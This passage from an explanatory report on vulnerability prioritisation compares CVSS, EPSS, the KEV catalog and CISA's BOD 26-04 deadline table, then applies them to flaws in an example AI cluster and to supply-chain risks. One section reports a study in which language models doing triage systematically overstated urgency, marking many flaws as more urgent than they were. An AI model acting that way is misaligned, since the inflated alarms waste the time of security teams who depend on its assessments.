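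Breaking ties differently could have reversed the 2026 result, however. In that group, 1,434 flaws were tied on CVSS score for the last 589 places, and four of them later entered the catalog. Places went to the earliest published flaws first and ran out among those published on 11 February. Three of the four had been published before then and got a place, but the fourth, published on 11 March, did not. Drawing the tied flaws at random would have given CVSS 2.6 finds on average, slightly fewer than EPSS's 3. With only 11 listed flaws in the group, the result isn't good evidence for either method. Ties hardly affect EPSS because its scores are much finer. Only seven flaws were tied at its cutoff in the 2025 group and five in the 2026 group.

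The CVSS results also depended on who assigned the scores. Suppliers and other outside organisations provided about 60% of the scores in each group. When the researchers excluded those scores, CVSS identified only one of the 40 flaws in the 2025 group and none of the 11 in the other group. NIST has since stopped routinely adding its own score where a supplier has given one, so teams will depend even more on scores from companies rating their own products.

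The 2025 result is a strong reason to prefer EPSS to CVSS for predicting attacks, but also a reason for caution about relying on either. Of the 40 flaws, 21 were on neither list, as were 6 of the 11 in the later group. Even the EPSS list from 2025 contained about 120 flaws for each one that CISA later added. Doubling the EPSS budget from 5% to 10% found only four more.

Attackers had often exploited flaws before the test began on day 30. CISA had already listed 92 flaws from the 2025 group by then, more than twice as many as it added in the next 180 days. A week after publication, when more of the listings were still to come, EPSS found 23 of 60 and CVSS found 14. A team that reviews its forecasts once a month will therefore miss many of the flaws for which a forecast would have been most useful.

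The test has limits besides the small numbers. CISA's catalog leaves out many exploited flaws, and the date of a listing isn't the date of the first attack. EPSS predicts observed activity within 30 days, not a CISA listing within 180, so the test can't show whether its probabilities are accurate. All the scores came from EPSS version 4, so the results may understate version 5's performance.

### Whether combining scores helps

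Simply merging the CVSS and EPSS lists from 2025 found about as many of the flaws that CISA later listed as using a longer EPSS list alone, even though the two original lists had only 268 flaws in common. The merged list contained 3,570 flaws, including 19 of the 40 that CISA later listed. The top 10% by EPSS contained 3,837 flaws, including 20 of the 40.

Shimizu and Hashimoto (2025), in *Vulnerability Management Chaining*, tested a more selective rule. A flaw is urgent if it has a CVSS score of at least 7.0 and is either in the KEV catalog or has an EPSS score of at least 8.8%. They applied the rule to 28,377 flaws published between April 2022 and April 2023. Security companies had publicly reported that 90 of these flaws were exploited.

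| Method | Coverage | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS of 7.0 or above | 90.0% | 0.5% |
| EPSS of 8.8% or above | 48.9% | 4.9% |
| KEV catalog alone | 86.7% | 74.3% |
| Combined rule | 85.6% | 9.1% |

Shimizu and Hashimoto emphasise that their rule is 18 times as efficient as CVSS and cuts the urgent workload by about 95%. That is a big improvement for a team that now repairs every flaw scored above 7.0. But the KEV catalog alone did better than the combined rule on both measures. Adding EPSS to the catalog found seven more of the 90 flaws, and the CVSS filter then removed eight. The researchers think two of those eight may have been mistakes.

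The design also favours the catalog. The study used the catalog and EPSS scores from 30 April 2023, the last day of the period, so both could reflect attacks that had already happened. The study therefore measures how well the rule recognises known attacks more than how well it predicts new ones.

Measured coverage also depends heavily on what counts as an attack. Shimizu and Hashimoto compare their figures with those of an earlier EPSS study that used 6.4 million exploitation records from commercial sources. In that study, the same EPSS threshold had 82% coverage and the KEV catalog only 5.9%, nearly the reverse of their result. Public reports describe much the same attacks that CISA lists, while sensors detect a large amount of activity that CISA doesn't list. An operator therefore needs to know which kind of attack a method was tested on before relying on its coverage figure.

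Hellsten and colleagues summarise a study of 600 Microsoft flaws from 2024 that compared CVSS, EPSS, Microsoft's own index and SSVC, which sorts flaws with a decision table. Only five flaws were in the top 100 of all four. Unrelated rankings would have shared fewer than one on average, so the systems agree a little, but not enough to be interchangeable. Of the flaws that attackers later exploited, fewer than 20% ever had an EPSS score above 50%, and more than 22% had no EPSS score before they were exploited.

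Hellsten and colleagues, some of whom work for the defence company Lockheed Martin, compared CVSS, EPSS, SSVC and Lockheed Martin's IronMiner score on 659 vulnerability records. The records came from 12 systems in a reconstruction of the Ukrainian power network that hackers attacked in 2015. For the 113 records with complete CVSS data, the version 2 and version 3 scores differed by 1.5 points on average, and by 5.7 in one case. Yearly EPSS and IronMiner, which are both meant to measure the threat of attack, ranked flaws similarly, with a correlation of 0.77. Both matched CVSS only moderately. SSVC put 621 of the 659 records in its least urgent category, so it did little to distinguish between flaws.

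They suggest merging the measures into a single number, for example by multiplying CVSS by an SSVC factor and by (1 + EPSS). They haven't tested this formula, and it gives likelihood far too little influence. A flaw with a 90% chance of exploitation gets a multiplier of 1.9 and one with a 0.1% chance gets 1.001, so a 900-fold difference in likelihood less than doubles the result. Multiplying the chance of an attack by the damage in money, as in the example of the two operators, avoids this problem. CVSS can help estimate the damage but can't replace an estimate of what the affected machine is worth.

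Ranking repairs instead of flaws can also help, because one update often fixes several flaws. In *KEVGraph*, Omondi (2026) planned upgrades for 924 projects that use npm, the main source of JavaScript packages. The projects had 1,046 known vulnerabilities, five of them in the KEV catalog. Ordering the upgrades by CVSS delayed the first repair of a KEV flaw until step 18. A planner that looked for the smallest set of upgrades, then scheduled the ones that fix KEV flaws early, repaired one at step 1. It needed 417 upgrades, compared with 419 for the CVSS ordering. The early repair is expected because the planner used the catalog to set the order, and five flaws are very few. But the result shows that repairing KEV flaws first needn't require more upgrades.

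### Language models as triage analysts

Scores can't account for what an operator uses a machine for. People can, but they are slow when there are thousands of flaws, and a language model might be faster. In *Prompting the Priorities*, Al Haddad, Ikram and colleagues (2025) asked four models to answer the questions that SSVC requires: whether attackers are exploiting a flaw, whether they can automate the attack, how much control it gives them, and how much it would harm the organisation's mission or people's wellbeing. They tested the models on 384 real flaws with 12 prompt wordings, using more than 165,000 queries.

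For the first three questions, the researchers compared the models' answers with CISA's published assessments. CISA doesn't assess harm to a particular organisation, so the researchers invented three settings: a power plant, a supermarket and a leisure centre. They measured accuracy on each question with the *F1 score*, which combines coverage and efficiency into a number from 0 to 1. The best model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, scored 0.79 on whether attackers were exploiting a flaw. Giving the models worked examples generally improved their answers.

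All four models overstated the urgency of flaws. Gemini produced about 22,200 correct recommendations and 11,900 that were too urgent. The other three, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek R1, produced more overly urgent recommendations than correct ones. This is a serious fault for a team short of time, because a ranking that marks most flaws as urgent gives little help in deciding which to fix first.

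Today's models are far more capable, so these error rates are out of date. The tendency to overstate urgency is still worth checking for before a team lets a model reorder its queue. The check should use flaws disclosed after the model's training ended, because with older flaws, a model may seem to predict attacks that it has actually read about.

Language models are probably most useful for facts about the operator's own site, such as whether a flawed program is reachable from outside or handles model weights, because staff can check the answers. They can't check a model's guess that a flaw has a 3% chance of exploitation, and EPSS already provides such estimates for free.

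### Whether past attacks still predict future ones

EPSS is trained on past attacks, most of which people carried out without much help from AI. Writing an exploit used to take skill and time, so published exploit code was a good sign that attacks would follow. If AI lets attackers write their own exploits quickly and with little skill, the absence of published code will be weaker evidence that a flaw won't be attacked, and attackers may start to target flaws that used to be too much trouble.

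The best recent evidence is Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), which covers January 2025 to August 2026. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Google saw attackers exploit only 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in 2026. That is about a sixth of VulnCheck's 1.4%, so such shares depend heavily on who is counting.

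The number of exploited flaws still rose, from 127 in all of 2025 to 141 in the first eight months of 2026. *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026) gives the monthly averages as 10.5 and 18. *Zero-days*, flaws that attackers use before the supplier knows about them, rose from 8 a month to 11, with a jump to 22 in August. The rest, which Google calls *n-days*, therefore rose from about 2.5 a month to 7. Google thinks attackers may be using AI to turn patches and published exploit code into working attacks faster.

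EPSS can help only with n-days, because a zero-day usually has no CVE number to score. N-day attacks have nearly tripled, which makes good forecasts more valuable, provided they still work.

If AI doubled the chance of an attack on every flaw, EPSS would underestimate the danger but still rank the flaws correctly, which is what a team with a fixed budget needs. If AI changed which flaws attackers prefer, the ranking would be wrong too.

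Google's figures point to some of the second kind of change. Exploited flaws that it rates as high risk rose from 28 in 2025 to 75 in eight months of 2026, or from 22% of all exploited flaws to 53%. One of its analysts told Greig (2026), in *Google*, that the company uses this rating for flaws that attackers can exploit reliably, usually on a wide scale, and without major obstacles. Attackers seem to be concentrating on flaws that work well against many targets. A model trained mostly on data from earlier years could score such flaws too low until its builders retrain it.

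Half of the flaws that Google identified as probably AI-discovered let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26% of the others. Google attributes much of this difference to researchers using their AI tools on critical software. An AI agent called Hacktron found one such flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access products. One group of attackers was exploiting the flaw within four days of disclosure, and five more groups were doing so by day seven.

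One case is not enough to establish a trend, and Google itself calls the exploitation of AI-discovered flaws an early indicator. VulnCheck found that attackers exploit these flaws about as often as others, so discovery by AI is not yet a good reason to give a flaw higher priority.

VulnCheck's other figures for the first half of 2026, which Poireault reports, suggest a slower change than Google's. The number of flaws attackers exploited within 31 days of publication stayed at roughly 200 per half-year, and the share exploited on or before publication day fell from 29% to 23%. But the median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days to 80. VulnCheck's data also stop in June, before the jump in zero-days that Google saw in August. In May, Google reported finding, for the first time, an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believed AI had helped develop.

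Version 3 of EPSS lost only a little accuracy in two years, but those years came before the recent surge. Version 5's training data covers only a few months of the surge. Its ranking of flaws is probably still much better than chance for widely used software, where sensors record plenty of attacks. Its exact percentages deserve less trust, especially when a team multiplies them by large losses.

EPSS has the least history to draw on for AI software. Google tracked 2,076 flaws in such software, more than 1,500 disclosed in 2026. Of the 2026 flaws, 782 were in tools that coordinate AI agents and 212 were in software that runs models for customers. Nearly a quarter of those 212 involved interfaces that need no login or let attackers trick a server into sending requests for them. Google had confirmed exploitation of only a handful of flaws in AI software and had seen no zero-day attacks on it.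 A low EPSS score for a flaw in an AI gateway may therefore mean only that few attackers have tried to exploit it yet. If the gateway faces the internet and stores customers' keys, its operator should immediately fix any flaw that allows an easy remote takeover, whatever its score.

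## Turning evidence into repair deadlines

A security team may know that a flaw has a CVSS score of 8.8 and a 5% chance of exploitation in the next month, and still not know whether to install the fix tonight or in the spring. Estimating the expected loss, as in the example of the two operators, would help, but no team can do that for thousands of flaws a week. Many teams base their deadlines on CVSS instead. A critical flaw might get 14 days, for example, according to *Understanding CISA BOD 26-04* (Carpenter, 2026). But CVSS is a weak predictor of attacks, so deadlines based on it have the same weakness.

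In June 2026 CISA ordered US federal civilian agencies to set repair deadlines by answering four yes-or-no questions about a flaw and looking up the result in a table.

### Questions in place of a score

The idea comes from *Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization* (SSVC), which the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a security group at Carnegie Mellon University, introduced in 2019. Someone using SSVC answers a few multiple-choice questions, then looks up the answers in a table that gives an action for each combination, such as repairing the flaw immediately or waiting for the next routine update. The method is "stakeholder-specific" because software makers, operators and government agencies make different decisions, so they need different questions.

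CVSS also starts with multiple-choice questions, but its formula merges the answers into one number. A score of 8.8 can mean that the attacker needs a login, that a victim has to open a file, or that the attacker has to be on a neighbouring network. An operator might have good reasons to treat these three flaws differently, but they look the same in a list of scores. In an SSVC table the answers stay visible, so two analysts who disagree about a deadline can find the question they answered differently and check the facts.

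The drawback is that simple answers lose detail. Two flaws that nobody has exploited get the same answer to a question about past exploitation, even if one has an EPSS score of 60% and the other 0.1%. Flaws with the same answers also get the same deadline, so a team still needs a way to order its work within each group, and EPSS is a sensible choice.

### Four questions and sixteen combinations

CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) is a binding operational directive, an order that federal civilian agencies have to follow by law. It asks four questions, which CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* defines more precisely:

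- Is the flaw in the KEV catalog?
- Is the machine publicly exposed? It is if people who haven't logged in, or whom the operator has no reason to trust, can get to it over a public network such as the internet.
- Can attackers automate the attack? They can if software can reliably do the first four steps: finding targets, preparing the exploit, delivering it and using it.
- Does the attacker gain partial or total control? Control is total if the attacker can make the flawed software do anything, or can read all the information on the system.

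CISA adds its answers to three of the questions to CVE records through a programme called Vulnrichment, although some records still lack them. Each agency has to work out which of its machines are exposed, since the same program may be reachable from the internet at one site and run on a closed network at another. The process does not use CVSS or EPSS scores.

Four questions with two answers each make 16 combinations. This is CERT/CC's full table, with the most urgent combinations first:

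| In KEV catalog | Publicly exposed | Automatable | Control gained | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days and forensic check |
| Yes | Yes | No | Total | 3 days and forensic check |
| Yes | No | Yes | Total | 3 days and forensic check |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Partial | 3 days |
| No | Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days |
| Yes | Yes | No | Partial | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Yes | Partial | 14 days |
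| Yes | No | No | Total | 14 days |
| Yes | No | No | Partial | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Yes | Partial | 14 days |
| No | Yes | No | Total | 14 days |
| No | Yes | No | Partial | 60 days |
| No | No | Yes | Total | 60 days |
| No | No | Yes | Partial | 60 days |
| No | No | No | Total | Next system upgrade |
| No | No | No | Partial | Next system upgrade |

The *forensic check*, which CISA calls forensic triage, means examining the machine to find out whether an attacker has already broken in. "Next system upgrade" means the next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild, which could be years away.

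AFCEA's *CISA Issues Binding Directive on Security Updates to Federal Agencies* quotes a rule of thumb that Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, gave reporters. A flaw with three or more "yes" answers must be fixed within three days, with total control counted as a "yes". The table fits this rule exactly. Any flaw in the KEV catalog must be fixed within 14 days, whatever the other answers are. The forensic check applies when a flaw is in the catalog, gives total control, and is either on an exposed machine or open to automated attack.

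Some security vendors have summarised the table wrongly. Tenable wrote that every flaw in the catalog that gives total control needs a three-day repair and a forensic check, even if the machine isn't exposed and attackers can't automate the attack. The table allows 14 days in that case and requires no check. Forward Networks made the opposite mistake. It described the check only for flaws with four yeses, so an agency that relied on its summary could skip the check for two of the three combinations that require it.

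Agencies can wait for the next upgrade if all four answers are "no", or if the flaw gives total control and the other three answers are "no". Tenable also wrote, incorrectly, that they can wait only in the first case. This error matters more for an AI company, because the second case can describe a serious flaw on an isolated server full of model weights.

### What the directive replaced and whom it binds

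BOD 26-04 revokes and replaces two earlier directives, as ExecutiveGov reported. BOD 19-02, from 2019, covered internet-accessible systems and gave agencies 15 days to fix critical flaws and 30 days to fix high-severity ones. BOD 22-01, the directive behind the KEV catalog, normally allowed two weeks for a newly listed flaw, or six months if its CVE number dated from before 2021, whether or not the affected system was exposed to the internet. Agencies had to report their progress but faced no penalty for missing a deadline, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*.

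The two old directives could also leave out dangerous flaws. Neither set a deadline for fixing a flaw on an internal machine until CISA had evidence that attackers had used it. The new table sets a 60-day deadline for such a flaw if attackers could automate the attack, even if CISA has no evidence of one yet.

The directive binds federal civilian agencies but excludes national security systems and certain systems that the Department of War and the intelligence agencies run. Contractors have to comply only if their contracts require it, but CISA told agencies to review those contracts. FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, is also adopting matching rules. A private AI company that doesn't work for the government doesn't have to follow the table, although CISA (2026) recommends the approach to any organisation.

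Agencies had to start revising their policies immediately and had 60 days to update their procedures. The full timelines apply from 7 December 2026, 180 days after CISA issued the directive.

### Whether three days is realistic

CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* reports CISA's estimate that, under these deadlines, 1% of one large agency's instances would be urgent and more than 60% could be deferred. If the agency had 200,000 instances, about 2,000 would be due in three days, more than 120,000 could wait for an upgrade, and at most 78,000 would be due within 14 or 60 days. Butera hopes the time saved on low-risk flaws will make the three-day repairs possible.

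Critics doubt that it will. Beardsley, the KEV catalog's former head, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent and is "dubious" that more than a hundred agencies can meet them. The law firm Wiley, in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), calls the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic". Carpenter notes that the deadlines run in calendar days, so the fix for a flaw listed on a Friday is due on Monday. Large organisations often need approval for changes from a committee, which may not meet in that time. Butera replies that CISA considered what agencies could manage and so didn't choose a 24-hour deadline.

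CISA has already set deadlines this short. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* on Tuesday 27 October 2026 that agencies had two days left to deal with flaws in the programming language PHP, while the extent of successful attacks was still unclear. A team can sometimes fix a web server that quickly, but the median time to fully repair a KEV flaw is 43 days, so most organisations would have to change how they work to do it routinely.

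The 1% figure also comes from a single agency, which presumably runs a wide mix of equipment. An AI cluster may have thousands of identical servers, so a single flaw in their management controllers can make them all urgent to fix on the same day. To update 5,000 controllers in 72 hours, staff would have to finish about 70 an hour, day and night. The operator of such a cluster should practise the update on a few racks before it has to update every server.

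The directive also depends on a fix being available. Wiley points out that the guidance doesn't cover flaws with no patch, or flaws that attackers use before CISA lists them. CISA treats installing the patch as the normal remedy and asks agencies with severe difficulties to contact it. If CISA had listed the 2025 AMI flaw on the day AMI announced it, owners of Gigabyte servers might have had to contact CISA, because Gigabyte's advisory came 45 days later.

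### How to check for an intruder

A patch doesn't remove an intruder, so the directive combines its most urgent repairs with a forensic check. CISA's implementation guidance recommends a timetable for the check, measured in hours from when CISA adds the flaw to the KEV catalog. Inside Privacy, a blog from the law firm Covington, summarises the timetable.

| Hours after listing | What the team does |
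|---|---|
| 0–2 | Confirms that the flaw needs a check, calls in the response team, identifies the systems that may be affected and sets up communications that don't depend on them |
| 2–24 | Saves evidence, starting with data that disappears when a machine loses power, then installs critical patches |
| 6–24 | Contains the affected systems without destroying evidence or alerting the intruder too early |
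| 24–48 | Looks for unauthorised access, movement to other machines, hidden ways back in, and data that somebody has gathered or copied out |
| 48–72 | Writes a report with a timeline, the technical findings, the actions taken and the recommended next steps |

The team collects evidence before it installs the patch because many patches require a restart, which erases the machine's memory. Some malicious programs exist only in memory, so a team that patches first could destroy the only sign of a break-in. But attackers can still use the flaw while the team collects evidence. The team can reduce this risk by first blocking outside access to the machine, provided that this doesn't prompt an intruder to hide.

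Two hours is very little time to find every affected machine, so the operator needs an up-to-date inventory beforehand. Scanners can fill some gaps in it. Greenbone, for example, sells one that can check over the network whether a server has the flawed AMI controller.

In *Prep for CISA's New Patch Requirements and Timelines* (2026), IANS Research expects most checks to be searches for known signs of an attack, such as particular files or network addresses, but advises agencies to prepare for deeper investigations. These searches are quick and may be enough to find a criminal who uses the same tools on everyone, though they are much less likely to find a spy who has prepared new tools for one company. A developer of secret models should therefore do the deeper investigation on any system that could give an attacker access to the weights.

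The team has to check management controllers separately, because a memory copy taken from the server's operating system doesn't include the controller's memory. This means comparing the controller's firmware with a clean copy from the server maker and reading any logs the controller has kept.

The repair timetable starts on the day CISA lists a flaw, but attackers may have broken in much earlier. CISA listed the LiteLLM command flaw a month after its publication, so an operator that searched only the previous week's logs could have missed an intruder. The search should go back at least to the flaw's publication, and further if older logs are available.

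### Six findings in an AI cluster

Suppose a scan of a company's AI cluster finds six known flaws. The company and its network are invented, but the flaws are real, and the answers come from published records.

The first is the command flaw in the LiteLLM gateway, which an attacker can exploit with any valid key. It is in the KEV catalog. In the CVE Program's *CVE-2026-42271* (2026), CISA assesses that the flaw gives attackers total control but that they can't automate the attack.

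A server that runs models for customers with vLLM, a popular open-source program, has two more flaws. In CVE Program's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026), an error message reveals a memory address, and an attacker who combines this leak with a flaw in a video and image decoder can run code on the server. CISA judges that attackers can automate this attack and gain total control. The other flaw, in CVE Program's *CVE-2026-22773*, lets a user crash the server with a specially made image. It gives partial control, and CISA considers it hard to automate. Neither record shows a KEV listing.

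The fourth finding is the AMI flaw in the servers' management controllers. It is in the KEV catalog. Its National Vulnerability Database entry and CVE record show that attackers can automate the attack and gain total control, which is the only other information needed to use the table.

The fifth is in Ray, a program that distributes jobs across a cluster. Outsiders can run their own code through its job-submission interface. According to the CVE Program's *CVE-2023-48022*, attackers can automate this and gain total control. The record had no KEV entry in May 2026.

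The last case is the Nvidia Container Toolkit flaw that Wiz disclosed in 2025, on an isolated server that stores secret model weights. According to GCVE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025), the flaw lets an attacker run code with elevated permissions. In the CVE Program's *CVE-2025-23266*, CISA rates the attacker's control as total and the attack as not automatable, and the record shows no KEV listing.

| Finding | In KEV catalog | Automatable | Control | Deadline if exposed | Deadline if not exposed |
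|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM gateway | Yes | No | Total | 3 days and forensic check | 14 days |
| vLLM server, memory leak | No | Yes | Total | 3 days | 60 days |
| vLLM server, crash | No | No | Partial | 60 days | Next system upgrade |
| AMI management controllers | Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days and forensic check | 3 days and forensic check |
| Ray job scheduler | No | Yes | Total | 3 days | 60 days |
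| Nvidia Container Toolkit on weights server | No | No | Total | 14 days | Next system upgrade |

At first, outsiders can reach everything except the weights server. The team therefore has three days to fix four of the findings, and must also run forensic checks on the gateway and the controllers. It has 60 days to fix the vLLM crash, and the toolkit can wait for an upgrade. In practice, the team would fix both vLLM flaws together, because version 0.14.1 fixes both.

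The old directive allowed more time to fix the two listed flaws. NVD's *CVE-2026-42271 Detail* shows that agencies had 14 days, from 8 to 22 June, to fix the gateway flaw. They had 21 days to fix the controller flaw. Under the new table, this company would have had three days to fix each.

### What changes when outsiders lose access

The company now blocks outside connections to all its machines and requires staff to use a private network. It may have made this change in an afternoon, without installing any patches. Only the controllers still need to be fixed within three days. The gateway has 14 days, the vLLM memory leak and Ray have 60, and the other two findings can wait for the next upgrade.

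The directive allows this because its deadlines change when the facts change. But if someone reconnects the gateway to the internet, the three-day deadline returns, and if CISA lists the Ray flaw, that repair becomes urgent wherever Ray runs. An operator therefore has to monitor exposure continuously, because a deadline could start and expire between quarterly scans.

Blocking outside access to the controllers is worthwhile because it removes the easiest way to reach them. It doesn't extend their repair deadline, though, because an attacker already inside the network could attack them automatically, one after another.

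A company with public customers can't hide its whole service, but it can hide the vLLM server behind the gateway. If the gateway passes customers' images on to vLLM, a stranger can still send it a harmful one. The server would no longer count as exposed under Inside Privacy's description of the machines that agencies have to label, which covers those that outsiders can reach at an internet address. CERT/CC's definition covers machines that untrusted people can access over a public network, and the cautious reading is that this still includes the vLLM server. The memory leak should therefore keep its three-day deadline until the operator has installed the fix or stopped accepting images.

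The forensic check has a more serious problem. When the company takes the gateway offline, the table's repair deadline changes from three days with a check to 14 days without one. But if attackers broke in last week, they are still there. Operators should base the decision to check on whether the machine was exposed at any time since the flaw became public, and use its current exposure only to set the repair deadline.

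### Where the table fits AI systems badly

The Ray flaw's deadline depends heavily on whether CISA has listed it. Tenable's *CVE-2023-48022* links to reports of real attacks, including a self-spreading botnet on Ray clusters in November 2025. Ray's supplier disputes that this is a flaw, saying Ray is meant only for strictly controlled networks, but attackers can exploit it regardless. Newer versions let customers require a login token. The dispute may help explain why CISA hasn't listed the flaw, because CISA lists only flaws with a clear remedy.

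If the Ray flaw were in the KEV catalog, its repair would be due in three days, with a forensic check, even on an internal network. Without an entry, the deadline there is 60 days. A private operator can avoid this problem by basing urgency on reliable evidence that attackers have used a flaw, whether from CISA, VulnCheck, suppliers or investigators, rather than on a KEV entry alone. This would make more repairs urgent, so a team that can barely manage CISA's list may want to apply the wider test only to its most important systems.

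The table also treats each flaw separately. CISA's answer that attackers can't automate the LiteLLM attack makes sense if they need a valid key. But they may not need one if they also exploit the Starlette flaw. If CISA counted the attack as automatable, the deadline for an internal gateway would drop from 14 days to three, with a forensic check. An operator that has both flaws should answer the questions for the two together.

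For an AI company, the most important factor the table leaves out is the value of what the machine holds. In the example, the company must fix a crash bug on an exposed vLLM server within 60 days, but may leave the toolkit flaw on its weights server until the next rebuild. The crash bug might interrupt service for an hour, while the toolkit flaw could help someone steal the company's most valuable asset. Although the weights server is isolated, an insider or an attacker with a stolen staff account might still reach it.

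Suppose the next rebuild is 18 months away, the chance of a theft through this flaw is 0.5% a year, and a theft would cost $500 million. The expected loss from waiting is

0.005 × 1.5 × $500 million = $3.75 million.

If the company repairs the flaw in 14 days, the expected loss falls to about $96,000. Even an expensive interruption to the server's work would probably cost less than that reduction.

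Leaving out a system's value makes the rules easier to apply and enforce. CISA can answer three of the questions once for everybody, and auditors can test exposure with a scan. If agencies judged the importance of their own systems, some would call all of them essential, and others would call none essential to avoid the work. The deadlines are only upper limits, so anyone can still repair a valuable server sooner. But an operator that adopts the table as its whole policy gives its staff no reason to repair that server early.

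### Adding a question about value

CISA's earlier SSVC tree, from 2022, did include the consequences of an attack. Security Magazine lists two inputs besides exploitation, control and automation: how much the organisation's mission depends on the product, and how much an attack would harm the public's well-being. The tree's four outcomes ranged from Track, which meant following the normal update schedule, to Act, which meant repairing as soon as possible and involving the organisation's leaders.

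Restoring those questions wouldn't be enough to protect the weights server. If a flaw gave an attacker total control but hadn't been exploited, and attacks using it were hard to automate, the 2022 tree put it in the second-lowest category, even when the mission impact was high. That category called for closer monitoring but allowed repair on the normal schedule. The mission question also fits theft poorly, because a company can keep running its model after someone has copied it.

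A company with secret weights would do better to ask whether an attacker could use the flaw to copy or change something the company can't get back. If so, and if the flaw gives total control, the company could set a 14-day repair deadline, unless CISA's table gives a shorter one.

Once outsiders have lost access to the cluster, this rule brings the toolkit repair forward from the next upgrade to 14 days. The deadline for the vLLM memory leak also drops from 60 days to 14 if that server runs a secret model, because the weights are in its memory. The same applies to the Ray flaw if Ray can start jobs on machines that hold weights. The question has to cover everything an attacker could reach from the flawed machine, not just the files stored on it.

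A company that runs a public model for hospitals would need to ask a different question, such as whether an attack could interrupt a service that people's safety depends on. The vLLM crash would matter most to that company, and 60 days would be too long to wait for a fix. It could set a 14-day deadline for such flaws, even though they allow only partial control, and leave the weights server on CISA's schedule, since anyone can already download the weights.

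Either operator should decide which systems qualify before it looks at their flaws, or managers will be tempted to choose whichever answer gives them less work. Keeping the list of qualifying systems short limits the extra work. In the earlier illustration, 120,000 instances could wait for an upgrade. If 2% of them were on qualifying systems, the new question would move at most 2,400 into the 14-day group.

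A 14-day deadline will sometimes still be too soon, for example when a training run has three weeks left. The operator can then limit who may start containers on the server, monitor it more closely and install the update when the run ends. The operator should also test updates before installing them on an isolated server, since an update from a compromised supplier could let an attacker in. Someone with authority over both the training schedule and security should approve the delay and set a new date, so that the repair doesn't wait until the next rebuild by default.

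## Ranking supply-chain threats with little or no record of attack

CISA's table doesn't cover tampered chips, hidden radios in power units or suppliers who stop sending spare parts, and operators have very few past attacks of these kinds to learn from. They still have to decide how much to spend on guarding against these threats, sometimes before construction of the data centre starts.

Public discussion of supply-chain threats often merges three claims: that an operator depends on a supplier, that the supplier could sabotage the equipment, and that somebody has sabotaged it. These claims need different evidence and call for different defences. For example, a spare transformer protects an operator if the supplier stops delivering, but it may not protect against sabotage if it came from the same factory as the original, because someone could have tampered with both.

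### Dependence on foreign equipment

The evidence of dependence on foreign suppliers is strong. *Securing the Modern Grid* (Culler, Stolworthy and colleagues, 2025), a study from Idaho National Laboratory, puts Chinese manufacturers' share of essential grid components at 70–90%. Those components include batteries, control systems and *inverters*, which turn direct current from batteries or solar panels into the alternating current that buildings and the grid use. The lawyer Martin (2026), in *Foreign Inverter Ban*, reports a US government finding that companies headquartered in the US supplied only 7% of the inverters shipped in the country in 2020.

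The figures for transformers are less specific. E&E News' *China and America's 400-ton electric albatross* reports that about 85% of US utilities' new transformer orders went abroad over roughly the 2010s. That figure covers all foreign countries, so China's share could be much smaller. The largest units are the hardest to replace. The US grid has about 2,000 transformers operating at 345 kilovolts or more, and Culler and colleagues write that the country lacks the factories to make such units.

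Some of the dependence is on allies. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) reports that one Taiwanese company, ASPEED, makes 70% of the world's management-controller chips. Harris and Harris, who run Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government, expect China to try to infiltrate ASPEED.

The harm a supplier could do by withholding spares depends on how often parts fail and how long a replacement takes, neither of which market share measures. Suppose a site has ten transformers, each with a 1% chance of failing in a year, and the operator can't buy a replacement for three years. The chance that at least one fails in that time is 1 − 0.99^30, or 26%. If the operator keeps one spare in storage, the chance of a failure it has no spare for falls to under 4%. The spare is just as useful if a strike or a shortage causes the delay, so the operator doesn't have to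 guess at China's intentions.

Harris and Harris predict that China will quietly divert transformers, generators and other parts to its own AI projects, so that American buyers wait longer and longer. They admit that buyers would probably blame high demand, since many of these parts are already on back order for years. Longer waits are therefore weak evidence of diversion. The evidence would be stronger if a Chinese supplier delivered late to American data centres but on time to similar buyers elsewhere.

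### What a supplier or an intruder could do

Some suppliers may be able to switch off equipment they have already sold, even if it contains no hidden parts. Manufacturers design inverters to accept updates and maintenance over a remote connection, and whoever controls that connection may also control the inverter.

In November 2024, some inverters in the United States that contained hardware and software from Deye, a Chinese manufacturer, stopped working and displayed an error message. In heise online's *Deactivated Deye and Sol-Ark inverters in the USA*, Deye says that only a few devices showed the message and that it did not control them remotely. BornCity's *Deye deactivates solar inverters in USA, UK and Pakistan* attributes the shutdown to Deye and reports that only inverters without an internet connection would keep working. If BornCity is right, a manufacturer remotely disabled its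 customers' equipment, but that alone wouldn't make it sabotage by a state.

Outsiders may be able to do the same. CISA's *EG4 Electronics EG4 Inverters (Update A)* describes a flaw in inverters from a US-based company, so an operator that had avoided Chinese brands could still have had the problem. Someone who knew a device's serial number could get in by guessing PINs until the system confirmed the right one. The company fixed this on its own servers in April 2025.

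Control Global's *DNI identifies Chinese transformers as cyber vulnerable risks* quotes a US National Intelligence Estimate, which judges that China's lead in transformers, circuit breakers and inverters for the highest-voltage lines "creates cyber vulnerability risks". The passage warns about capability but doesn't allege an attack.

The US Department of Energy considers a single compromised inverter unlikely to affect the whole grid. A coordinated attack on many inverters could do more damage but would be harder to carry out. A data centre is a much smaller system, and compromising a few identical units in its backup power supply could be enough to stop it. pv magazine's *U.S. authorities find no definitive evidence of hidden devices* (2026) reports that the department advises finding out how each device can communicate and disabling any connections that aren't needed. The department also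 suggests analysing firmware in detail and using American maintenance companies. Disabling unused connections is the best place to start, because it is cheap and works against both hostile manufacturers and ordinary hackers.

### Evidence that somebody has tampered

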